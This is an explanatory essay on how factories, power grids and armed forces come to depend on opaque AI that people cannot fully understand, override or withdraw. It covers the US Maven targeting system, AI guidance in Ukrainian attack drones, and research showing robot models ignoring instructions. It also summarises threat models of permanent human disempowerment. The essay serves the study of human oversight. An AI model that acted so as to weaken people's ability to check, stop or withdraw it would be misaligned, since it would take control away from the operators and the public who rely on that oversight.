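# Dependence on industrial and military AI that people cannot fully understand or reject

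## What it means to depend on a system one cannot understand or reject

Companies, utilities and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help run physical operations such as power grids, production lines and military logistics. Much of this software learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules written by engineers, and often nobody can work out why it produced a particular result. An organisation that relies on such software for long enough may lose the ability to do the work any other way, leaving its staff to act on outputs they can neither check nor refuse. People worried about this combination well before modern AI.

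Operators in an electricity grid's control room must match generation to demand at every moment and keep each line below the load it can safely carry. They work through *operational technology*, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. It brings them readings from across the network and lets them open or close switches many kilometres away. AI can help them forecast. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a way to improve forecasts and give operators real-time recommendations at critical moments.

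AI can also advise operators on switching. When a line nears overload, operators can often relieve it by changing how a substation connects its lines, which sends the power along a different path. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrates software that searches for such changes and produces a ranked list in under a second. The operator simulates the power flows that candidates would produce and makes the final choice. This arrangement, in which a person must approve an action before the system carries it out, is called *human in the loop*.

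*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision aid to reach a transmission operator's control room. It shows evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a simpler tool would give one recommendation to accept or reject. This design is meant to keep operators from relying on the tool too much or too little.

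None of this requires a *frontier model* (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) or a *multimodal system* (one that combines several kinds of data). A grid operator could well want a multimodal system, though, to read satellite pictures of cloud, written outage reports and meter data together.

### Use and dependence

People *depend* on a system when they rely on it for a function they could not perform acceptably without it in the time available. A control room can therefore use a forecast without depending on it. One practical test is to ask what would happen if the system stopped working for an hour, a week or a year.

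If a power grid's forecasting software fails for an hour, the effect is probably small, because the operators still have the last forecast and their own sense of how demand changes on a cold evening. If the software also acts by itself within seconds, no person can step in quickly enough, so the grid needs a *failsafe*, a mechanism that puts a process into a safe state when its controller fails.

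After a week the old forecast is useless, and the utility needs a *fallback* to make new ones. A fallback is the people, equipment and procedures that can do the work when the AI system is off. If the utility has kept an older statistical model and two employees who know how to run it, the week is tedious and expensive but no worse. If the older model uses the same weather feed that has just broken, it fails too. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent systems at once.

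A year is harder to think through because the grid changes while the tool is in use. Planners who trust the forecasts may connect more wind farms and run lines closer to their limits. Experienced forecasters retire. The manual methods that worked on the old grid may not be good enough for the new one, even if somebody still remembers them.

These answers can differ. A utility might manage without the system for an hour but not for a year. A factory might have nobody who can take over from its controller in the first minute, yet be able to buy a rival product within a few months.

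People can also disagree about what "acceptably" means. Without AI advice, operators could maintain the power supply by leaving wider safety margins and using more expensive generation. An engineer might consider that acceptable even if a finance director did not. Anyone who claims that a grid "cannot run" without some piece of software should specify the standard of service they mean.

### Override, shutdown and withdrawal

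People can reject an AI system in three ways. They can *override* it by refusing one output, as when an operator reads its switching advice and does something else. They can *shut it down*, perhaps for a night. Or they can *withdraw* it and stop using it for good.

An organisation may still be able to override a system's individual recommendations after it has lost the ability to stop using the system. Suppose a utility's software handles thirty congestion problems in an eight-hour shift, and an operator who distrusts its advice needs twenty minutes to solve one by hand. The operator can override any one recommendation, but solving all thirty problems by hand would take ten hours. That would require a second operator, whom the utility may have stopped employing when the software arrived.

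Withdrawing the tool takes more than extra staff for a night, because the utility has to train people, rewrite its procedures, end contracts and rebuild any other software that used the tool's output. If switching becomes expensive enough, the result is *lock-in*, in which people keep using a technology they would not choose afresh. The Pentagon undertook this kind of withdrawal when it moved to remove Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

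All this suggests a practical test with four parts. People can reject a system only if:

- they can see a reason to reject it;
- they have the authority to act;
- they have the time to act;
- they can bear the cost of doing without it.

If any part of the ability to reject a system is missing, the others are not enough. A statute can give operators the authority to refuse AI advice, and a working switch can give them the means. But neither helps an operator who has no grounds for doubting the advice, has only forty seconds left to decide, or knows that the crew cannot run the network by hand. Even operators with good grounds for doubt may accept the advice, because people are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

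The 2022 switching demonstration does fairly well on this test. The simulation can reveal a bad suggestion, the operator makes the final decision, and the advice arrives in under a second, which leaves time to check it. Operators also have more time because they deal with most congestion in advance. How hard it would be to work without the software depends on the fallback. No interface design can provide that fallback, and it is also the part most likely to change without a deliberate decision.

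### Why opacity is tolerable until people depend on the system

A system is *opaque* when people cannot work out why it gave an output or predict what it will do in a new case. Even people with a good deal of technical knowledge can find a system opaque. *What computers shouldn't do*, a computing lecture from the University of St Andrews, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess machine that played Garry Kasparov. Someone can know how the program works without knowing why it made a particular move.

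A system can also be clear to some people and opaque to others. Rosenberg (1980), in the MIT master's thesis *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, pointed out that an airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it daily and baffling to the analysts who try to modify it. In the control room, the users could easily be the ones who are baffled. The vendor's engineers may have a decent idea of why the software favours certain substations, but the person on shift needs that knowledge to have a reason to refuse.

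People often reasonably rely on things they do not understand when they can test them, monitor them and switch to an alternative. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed account of how it works. Trials showed that it helps, doctors use blood tests to detect a dangerous dose, and a patient who does badly on it can usually try something else.

Dependence weakens these substitutes. The option to stop using the system is lost first, more or less by definition. Monitoring becomes harder because people need something to compare the system's output with. Once nobody makes a second forecast, operators may discover an error only when the lines overload. Tests cover the conditions that engineers thought to test, so they may not show how the system will perform once the grid has many more wind farms.

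Dependence also raises how sure operators must be that an output is badly wrong before it makes sense to reject it. Let *p* be their estimate of the probability that it is badly wrong, *L* the loss if they act on it and it is wrong, and *C* the cost of doing without the system. If rejection would avoid the whole loss, it is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*. With a loss of 10 million dollars and a cost of 1 million, rejection is worthwhile if operators think the output has a more than 10 per cent chance of being badly wrong. If the fallback decays until doing without the system costs 8 million, they need to be more than 80 per cent sure. They will rarely be that sure about a system whose reasons they cannot inspect, because opacity makes it harder to find good grounds for suspicion.

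Rosenberg made a similar point more starkly, arguing that users of a very complex system must either do the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically, at which point their reliance becomes unjustified trust. Her argument draws on existing literature on computers and society and does not measure how often this happens. It also leaves out that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, which matters a great deal in practice. An operator can use a simulation built on known physics to confirm that a switching change relieves the line, without knowing why the software proposed it. But nobody can verify tomorrow's wind today, so an operator who doubts an opaque wind forecast can only consult its past record and other available forecasts.

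### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, had largely described the problem of depending on a system one cannot understand by 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) cited programs that learned to play checkers better by drawing on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, they could beat the person who had programmed them. He allowed that people might eventually understand every part of a machine's behaviour, but argued that this could happen long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would be too late to be of use.

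He thought that being able to stop the machine did not solve this, because people also need information to know when to stop it. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, an illness in which the muscles work but patients cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their limbs. With a fast enough machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." Under the four-part test, he was describing people who have authority and a switch but lack a reason and the time to use it.

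The argument does not depend on speed, as one of Wiener's own examples shows. A factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He had time to stop the plant but did not know he needed to. Wiener's military example was a forecast. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the button in a nuclear war, and that engineers would have to train them on war games because nobody could supply enough experience of real nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine could win on points at the cost of national survival.

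Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, believed that Wiener's prediction had come true by 1972. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) noted that some programs rest on an explicit theory, so a user who disputes a mathematics program's answer is, program errors aside, disputing the mathematics. But governments and armies also relied on huge programs that teams had patched together over years, and most of those programmers had left by the time anyone used the result. He had in mind target-selection systems in Vietnam and war games at the Pentagon. He argued that officials were therefore making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that nobody could safely change those rules because any large modification was likely to break the whole system.

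His best example is an ordinary one, the operating systems of certain large computers. Nobody liked them, he noted, yet the computers' owners could neither change them substantially nor get rid of them, because too many people had come to depend on them. The owners had lost the ability to withdraw from these systems, even though they were office systems that did not learn.

Weizenbaum developed the argument in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In a passage that Carr (2008) quotes at length in *Eliza's World*, he observed that a computer becomes indispensable once it is so thoroughly integrated into a structure that removing it would fatally impair the whole. He admitted that this was nearly a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into some activities may be an "irreversible commitment". He insisted that post-war society had not needed computers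 to survive, and came to need them only because it embraced them so eagerly. In the preface, part of which the magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted, he argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, whether or not computers can do them. It makes sense to decide this before adopting a computer, since removing it later may be impossible.

Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, replied to Carr by substituting "printing" for "computer" in the passage about indispensability, which read just as well. He argued that societies had made irreversible commitments to writing and printing and were better off for them, so indispensability alone is no reason to worry. He is right, and his point is a useful check on alarm about every technology people cannot imagine living without. But his argument does not address systems that are both indispensable and opaque. Weizenbaum's 1972 essay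 suggests a reply. When his father appealed to authority with the words "it is written", Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author and disagree. In the same way, a society that cannot do without printing can still reject any particular book.

### What is happening now and what is forecast

Some of this already happens. Utilities give grid operators AI forecasts and advice, and the makers of these systems often cannot explain individual outputs. Organisations also get stuck with software they dislike, as they did in Weizenbaum's day. There is less evidence that grid control depends on AI. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe grid operators who have limited access to automated decision aids and still rely on manual exploration and experience, so they seem largely able to work without AI. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, has warned that reducing human oversight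 can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect operations. That warning is about what can happen, and CIGRE set up a working group in 2022 to study AI in grid operation while its use was still spreading.

The larger claims are forecasts. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "enfeeblement" to mean humans coming to depend on AI for mental work they once did themselves, and they stress that this could happen without any single system behaving badly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has sketched a future in which competition puts anyone who withdraws from AI at too great a disadvantage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, go as far as permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future and every realistic means of regaining it. They note that many such scenarios rest on capabilities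 nobody has yet demonstrated or on social conditions that may never arise, and that evidence for one step does not establish the rest. They also don't count delegation alone as disempowerment, since people may hand over a great deal of work and still keep the right to decide, something to replace the system with, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

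## How AI is built into factories, power grids and armed forces

Much of the AI used with physical equipment does one narrow job, such as forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand. A multimodal system has a harder task because it must combine very different kinds of data. To warn a gas turbine's operators before a bearing fails, for example, it might combine thermal images of the casing, vibration readings taken all day, and a technician's note that the machine "sounds rough", each of which might look harmless on its own.

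### How a multimodal model combines data

The model first turns every piece of data into a *vector*, a fixed-length list of numbers, using a separate *encoder* for each kind of data. The image encoder cuts the thermal picture into small squares. A square of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel holds 768 numbers, and the encoder multiplies these by weights it learned in training to produce one vector. The text encoder splits the technician's note into words or parts of words and looks up a learned vector for each. A third encoder cuts the vibration signal into short stretches and converts each much as the image encoder converts a square.

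The vectors now have the same length, but only training makes them comparable. In one common method, engineers supply millions of captioned pictures. The training program adjusts the weights until each picture's vector is close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. After training, a picture of an overheated bearing and the words "overheated bearing" produce similar vectors. Engineers call the result a shared representation.

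Next, the model lets the vectors influence one another. Most current models do this with a calculation called *attention*. From each vector the model computes three further lists of numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that vector *i* gives to vector *j* is

a(i,j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σₘ exp(q(i)·k(m)/√d)

where *d* is the length of the query and key lists. The model then adds the weighted average Σⱼ a(i,j)·v(j) to vector *i*. In the turbine example, the words "sounds rough" could give a large weight to an odd stretch of vibration, so that the note and the reading together count for more than either would alone. The model repeats this step many times, with different weights each time.

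The final vectors can supply several kinds of output. A forecast might be a 30 per cent chance that the bearing fails within a month. A recommendation might be a sentence telling the crew to inspect it this week. A command might be a lower speed setting sent straight to the turbine's controller. The arithmetic inside the model is nearly the same in each case. The main difference is where engineers send the output, and they can turn a recommendation into a command with a fairly small change to the surrounding software.

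Some multimodal systems run a separate model on each kind of data instead of using a shared representation. Each model produces its own result, so people can look at it before ordinary software combines it with the others.

### Robots that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bracket in the left tray", and produces robot movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, which gave the approach its name in 2023, began as a model that answers questions about pictures. Its engineers wrote each movement as a short string of whole numbers from 0 to 255, which set how far to move the hand in each direction, how far to turn it and how far to close the gripper. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres along one axis, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. The model learned to produce these strings the same way it had learned to produce words.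 After each movement, the robot takes a new picture and the model computes the next one. Many later models produce a short burst of smooth movement at a time instead of one movement.

The robot is attractive because staff can give it a new job without writing a new program. But reliability is a problem because factories repeat the same action so often. A robot that makes one attempt a minute and succeeds 99 per cent of the time will fail about five times in an eight-hour shift. At 99.9 per cent, it will fail about once every two shifts. Long tasks fail more often because every step must succeed. If each of ten steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole job will succeed only about 90 per cent of the time.

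By 2025, companies were trying robots of this kind in factories and warehouses. To interpret the robots' success rates, a plant manager needs to know how often a person stepped in and whether the parts always arrived in the same position. One advantage of an unreliable robot is that the plant has to keep people nearby who can do the work. The risk of dependence grows once the robot is good enough for those people to leave.

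### The levels of an industrial site

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the *Purdue model*, which sorts equipment into levels from sensors and motors at the bottom to office computers at the top. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, published guidance that used this model to show where AI fits into operational technology. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom helped write the guidance.

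| Level | What is there | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors and other field devices | The devices supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers that regulate one process | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2 | Operators' screens and supervisory software for one line or process | Predictive models that alert operators to early signs of equipment trouble |
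| 3 | Supervisory systems for the whole site, including databases of past readings | Models that predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve office work, analyse exported plant data and look for cyberattacks |

The guidance covers both established and potential uses, so the table suggests where each kind of AI is used but not how many sites have AI at each level. Older kinds of machine learning typically work at Levels 0 to 3. *Large language models*, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply, typically work at Levels 4 and 5, on data that has already left the plant. The most capable and least understood models are therefore usually some distance from the machinery. For now, these agencies advise against letting a chatbot open valves, and they write that language models "almost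 certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

A water company could use AI at several levels. A sensor in a water main measures pressure at Level 0, and a controller at Level 1 speeds up a pump when the pressure drops. A small model on the controller might detect that the pump is drawing more current than usual. At Level 2 an operator gets an alert, and at Level 3 another model compares months of readings and recommends when to replace the pump. In the head office, a language model might summarise the month's faults for the finance department. Staff can write that summary by hand if the language model fails, but customers may lose water within minutes if the controller fails.

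The power-grid forecasting and switching tools that ERCOT and Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe belong at the supervisory levels. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that equipment makers increasingly build AI into their devices, including models that predict a grid's frequency. Some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. A utility can therefore acquire AI without intending to when it replaces old equipment, and managers who answer a survey about AI may not know they have it.

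The guidance covers predictive maintenance in more detail than any other use. In its invented example, a company wants 30 days' notice of a generator failure and hopes to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. These targets don't measure what real plants achieve. The only risk mentioned in the example is that the company might replace parts too early. It leaves out the more worrying error, in which the model misses a failure after the maintenance team has stopped making its own regular inspections.

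### Advice and direct control

CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish passive AI systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. Engineers can review a passive system's recommendation to replace a pump through their existing process for approving changes. An active system can make a problem worse before operators know about it. The agencies therefore want operators to limit active control without a human in the loop and to keep a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control. Delays also matter more in active systems, because a late command to a fast process can damage equipment.

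The boundary between advice and control is less clear in practice. A wind forecast looks like advice when an operator reads it on a screen. If scheduling software automatically uses the same forecast to decide which power stations to start, the forecast is part of the control system, even though the model sends no commands. To find out which kind of system they have, engineers need to trace each output to the first point where a person can stop it, which may be several steps later than the organisation chart suggests.

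### The Maven Smart System

Military targeting involves a similar chain. The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-enabled software for intelligence and targeting, and the data company Palantir is its lead contractor. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described it to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay" that combines data from many sources. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* sets out how it works:

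1. The software gathers data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. The sources available for targeting include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents.
2. Object-detection models search the images and video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review these labels.
3. The software puts the detections on one map, together with the positions of friendly forces and civilians.
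4. A large language model answers analysts' questions in ordinary language. A former Maven technology chief says that it can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help to develop courses of action.
5. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by measures such as time, distance and fuel.
6. The user orders the strike and watches its effects through the same feeds.

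Object detection determines what people will look at. A detection model scores each part of an image on how closely it resembles, say, a missile launcher, and engineers set the threshold score above which a box appears. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more real launchers unmarked. Analysts can reject a bad box fairly easily, but they are much less likely to notice an unmarked launcher, because nobody has time to watch all the video, which is why they use the software.

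The language model came later, and the evidence about it is thinner. An anonymous official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Some of the other evidence comes from Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, including a 2023 video of an imagined scenario. Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model until the Pentagon switched to other companies' models. An official described the switch as complete in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

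Maven has made targeting faster. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what CSIS says was possible before. CSIS also believes that this speed need not reduce the quality of decisions. But it gives figures only for speed and staffing, not error rates with and without the software, so readers must take its claim about quality largely on trust.

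It is also hard to say how much the human decision covers. A thousand strikes in a day is more than 40 an hour, though planners may have chosen many of the targets weeks earlier. Rozouvan (2026) talked to Palantir representatives in May 2026 and reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that an operator can approve a target and leave the software to make the whole connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. A person is still in the loop, but no one has to act after the approval.

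### Autonomous guidance in Ukrainian drones

Radio jamming is the main reason AI has been built into weapons in Ukraine. A pilot steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching video from its camera, so the drone is usually lost if jamming cuts the radio link. Jamming tends to be worst close to the target, where the pilot most needs control.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Smart weapons*, describes three uses of AI in drones. Software can work out a drone's position without satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Neural networks can pick out vehicles and people in the drone's video. A drone that has locked on to a target can keep flying towards it after losing its link to the operator. The ministry maintains that a human operator makes the final decision on what to attack.

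The TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, handles the last of these jobs. The operator picks a target from up to 1,000 metres away and the drone completes the attack by itself (DroneXL, 2026). The company claims that the module adds about 10 per cent to the price of a drone and makes strikes two to four times as effective, which would cut the cost of each successful strike by roughly 45 to 70 per cent. No independent test supports these figures, but other accounts also describe gains from such systems. *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports a finding by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, that they often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Ifri (2026), a French research institute, also concluded that even modest aiming software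 raised hit rates.

Recognition software is useful well before it is reliable. Ukraine's defence ministry reports that its Avengers platform detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment visible in video from the country's battlefield network, taking 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry does not give a false-alarm rate, which matters more for a drone that might attack whatever it detects.

#### How common it is

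In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* described AI as a partial addition to Ukrainian weapons, which typically did not find, select and attack targets by themselves. That September, the head of The Fourth Law predicted that most frontline drones would have AI guidance within six to nine months, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*.

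His deadline passed in June 2026, and public figures are not enough to tell whether he was right. In August the ministry counted more than 70 AI systems in use and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones. It said it aimed to fit AI to all frontline drones, but did not publish the share that already had it. DroneXL cites a report that factories fit TFL modules to tens of thousands of drones a month. Ukraine made over 2 million FPV drones in 2024, or about 170,000 a month, so at that rate TFL's modules could be in between an eighth and half of new drones. Other companies also sell modules, and total production may have changed a lot since 2024.

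The evidence is stronger for longer-range drones. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates their large-scale use of AI targeting to 2026, a year after it spread among FPV drones. The Hornet is an American-made attack drone with a range of over 200 kilometres. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months (about 110 a day) and that AI guided most of the strikes. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says AI is used in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian units show publicly. However, units choose which videos to publish and have little reason to include misses.

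A much larger figure, over 95%, often appears in the same discussions. It is the share of strikes carried out by drones, according to a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). The figure covers all drones, including those that a pilot steers all the way, so it does not show how many use AI.

#### What the operator decides

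The ministry's assurance that a human makes the final decision fits the TFL-1 well, because the operator picks out a particular vehicle. It is harder to apply to a drone that loses contact 100 kilometres behind the front. An expert told UNN that an operator can guide a weapon to the right area, after which it searches for and identifies the target independently. The person chooses the area and type of target, while the software chooses which truck to hit. The expert opposed complete autonomy because a navigation error on a long flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

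There is little evidence of fully autonomous attacks. Ministry rules prohibit them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* The one public claim of deaths is unconfirmed. It comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer who said that ten drones with no link to an operator hit two soldiers and a truck near Bakhmut about two years before he spoke. Ground robots are further from full autonomy. President Zelenskyy said they supported more than 20,000 missions in three months of 2026 (Associated Press, 2026), but Ifri found that most still needed manual or semi-autonomous control.

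### Adoption figures and the missing evidence of dependence

Most of the available figures count what organisations have bought or switched on. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir, which sells the system, claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS extrapolates from this to about 80,000 users a year later. These counts do not distinguish people who open Maven once a month from people who plan strikes on it all day. Funding is better evidence that the Pentagon means to keep the system. In March 2026 its deputy secretary ordered that Maven become a permanent budget item, and the department has requested 2.3 billion dollars for Maven and a companion system for the 2027 financial year.

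AI use elsewhere in the department can be shallow. One US official told Vincent of getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, because the Pentagon's general AI service could not connect to an inbox or run agents. An organisation could lose a tool this limited without much trouble.

None of these figures shows dependence. Measuring it requires switching the system off, or studying a real failure, and recording how well and how quickly people do the work without it. For industry, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need in an outage. They present this as a risk to manage and do not report how many plants it has happened in. Surveys of whether companies use AI would not provide that number either.

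Ukraine offers an unusually good natural comparison because its forces can also counter jamming without AI. They can fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and leaves no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones make up 70 per cent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This is strong evidence that short-range units can fight without AI guidance, although the cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control. It also suggests that jamming alone has not made AI indispensable near the front.

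Ukraine has few alternatives to AI-guided drones for hitting moving targets far behind the front line. Ifri puts the usual range of Russian fibre-optic drones at 10 to 25 kilometres, with some reports of 65, far short of the Hornet's 200. A drone without AI can still follow a programmed route to a fuel depot, but a moving truck is much harder to hit once the drone loses its link to the operator. Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply convoys is therefore the most plausible case of military dependence on AI so far. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that AI was a matter of national survival. He also estimated that a fully networked AI battlefield was three to five years away. Testing whether the convoy campaign depends on AI would require knowing how many convoys Ukraine could stop without it, and Ukraine has good reasons not to publish that.

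If 20 people using Maven can match 2,000 working without it, a corps that has only those 20 cannot keep up the same pace without the software. It might instead strike fewer targets, or concentrate on the most important ones, and its commanders might find that acceptable. The 2,000 worked with the technology of 2003, so the comparison overstates how many people would be needed to do the work without Maven today. CSIS reports no exercise in which the team of 20 did the same job with Maven turned off.

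## Why these systems cannot be fully understood

An engineer who wants to know why an ordinary plant controller stopped a pump can look up the line of code responsible. With modern AI this is often impossible, for four separate reasons. Training produces a huge set of numbers rather than a readable rule. When a model combines several kinds of data, it can be hard to tell which sensor drove its output. Systems that feed data to one another can behave in ways that nobody designed. Companies and armed forces also keep some of the details secret. A better contract can deal with secrecy but cannot make the numbers readable, so it helps to know which problem is present.

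### Learned parameters

An engineer can write a rule that stops a turbine when its vibration exceeds 7 millimetres a second. Anyone can read the rule, ask why the limit is 7 and work out what will happen at 8. A neural network trained to do the same job stores its behaviour in *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. A single layer that turns one list of 768 numbers into another of the same length has almost 590,000 parameters, and a large model has many such layers. The engineer can print every parameter, but no single one is the vibration limit.

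In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Labelling units one by one explains little, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Two models can also calculate the same outputs in different ways. One may rely on a sound pattern and the other on a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

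Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when someone with enough skill and time could understand it, but nobody has that skill and time. For example, if a review takes six months and the vendor retrains the model every three, the version under review will be obsolete before the review is finished. A system is opaque in principle when no user or developer is in a position to understand it at all. Wood and Rebera think virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. But one cause they give for opacity in principle is mathematics that nobody has worked out yet, so some of this opacity could be temporary.

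### Which input drove the output

Experiments on robots show that a multimodal system does not always weigh all of its inputs. If such a system warns that a bearing is about to fail, the crew would want to know whether the warning came from the thermal camera, the vibration sensor or the technician's note, and they could be wrong to assume that it was based on all three.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, on simulated robot arms. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1 per cent of its usual tasks with instructions and 69.1 per cent without them. The training data had paired each scene with only a few tasks, so the model could usually pick the right one from the images alone.

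The arm then received new instructions in familiar scenes, all of which it could physically carry out. It completed the new task 0.4 per cent of the time and the old one 78.6 per cent of the time. The model was relying on the picture and ignoring instructions that contradicted it. A plant manager who had seen only the 97 per cent result would reasonably have concluded that the robot followed instructions.

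Two further results support this explanation. OpenVLA-OFT's success without instructions fell to 10 per cent on a group of tasks that shared the same scene and could be told apart only by the instruction. When the researchers removed the object that belonged to the old task, three models' average success on new instructions doubled from 20 to 40 per cent. The best of the three did better than OpenVLA-OFT on the full set of new instructions, but it completed the new task only 13.2 per cent of the time and the old one 60.9 per cent. These were simulations with a narrow set of tasks, and more varied training might well reduce the problem. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes the same behaviour in a model that was given a string of random letters as its instruction. It picked up the salad dressing anyway, and when the dressing was missing, the arm closed on empty air.

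Models do not always favour images over text, and engineers have no general rule for predicting which input a model will favour. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) tested models that made decisions from images accompanied by false descriptions. Even when a model correctly rejected a false claim in a separate yes-or-no question, it still made the error in its decision in about a fifth of cases. Part of the apparent preference for text may come from the order in which the model receives the evidence. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) criticises an earlier comparison for moving the instructions along with the text, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

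A model's attention weights, which set how much each piece of data influences another, can mislead people trying to understand the model, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They swapped the object that a robot was supposed to pick up with another object. Five of the six models they tested almost always closed the gripper where the object used to be. In the sixth, π0.5, attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position. An engineer looking at a map of that attention would have thought the robot had found its target, but the arm reached the object in only 42 of 200 attempts.

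To find out why, the researchers blocked one route through the model at a time. By the stricter count they used for this test, the unmodified model succeeded 29 times. Blocking the route by which the instruction influences the reading of the image cut successes to 0, while blocking the direct route from the instruction to the movement raised them to 64. The model had located the object, but the direct route was sending the arm back to the old place.

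Blocking the direct route made almost no difference in the original scenes, where the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. An engineer who ran this test only under normal conditions would have concluded that the direct route hardly mattered. The turbine crew could be misled in the same way. Switching off one sensor at a time is a sensible test, but they will learn much more if they also feed the system conflicting readings.

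### Interaction and secrecy

Systems can also be hard to understand in combination, even when people understand each one separately. Suppose a wind forecast runs too high on cold mornings, and engineers tune the software that schedules power stations to allow for it. If the vendor then corrects the forecast, the software still adjusts for the old error and its schedules get worse, although neither program has a fault. Testing each system alone doesn't cover any of these interactions, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 with ten systems to 190 with twenty.

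CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI usually makes an industrial site more complex and its faults harder to trace. They also warn that tighter links between automated actions raise the risk of one failure setting off others. They present these as known risks but give no figures for how often they occur. Software can also become unintelligible without machine learning. In 1972, Weizenbaum described patched-together programs that had become so in much the same way.

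Secrecy differs from the other sources of opacity because somebody has the information. A vendor may know, but not have told the plant, that its product connects to outside computers or changes engineers' usual procedures. The agencies advise buyers to demand a list of the product's software components, ask where its models run, and require the vendor to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Secrecy also obstructs research into the other sources of opacity. Researchers need access to a model's internal values to study its calculations, but Barez and colleagues note that organisations that use a model often do not have that access.

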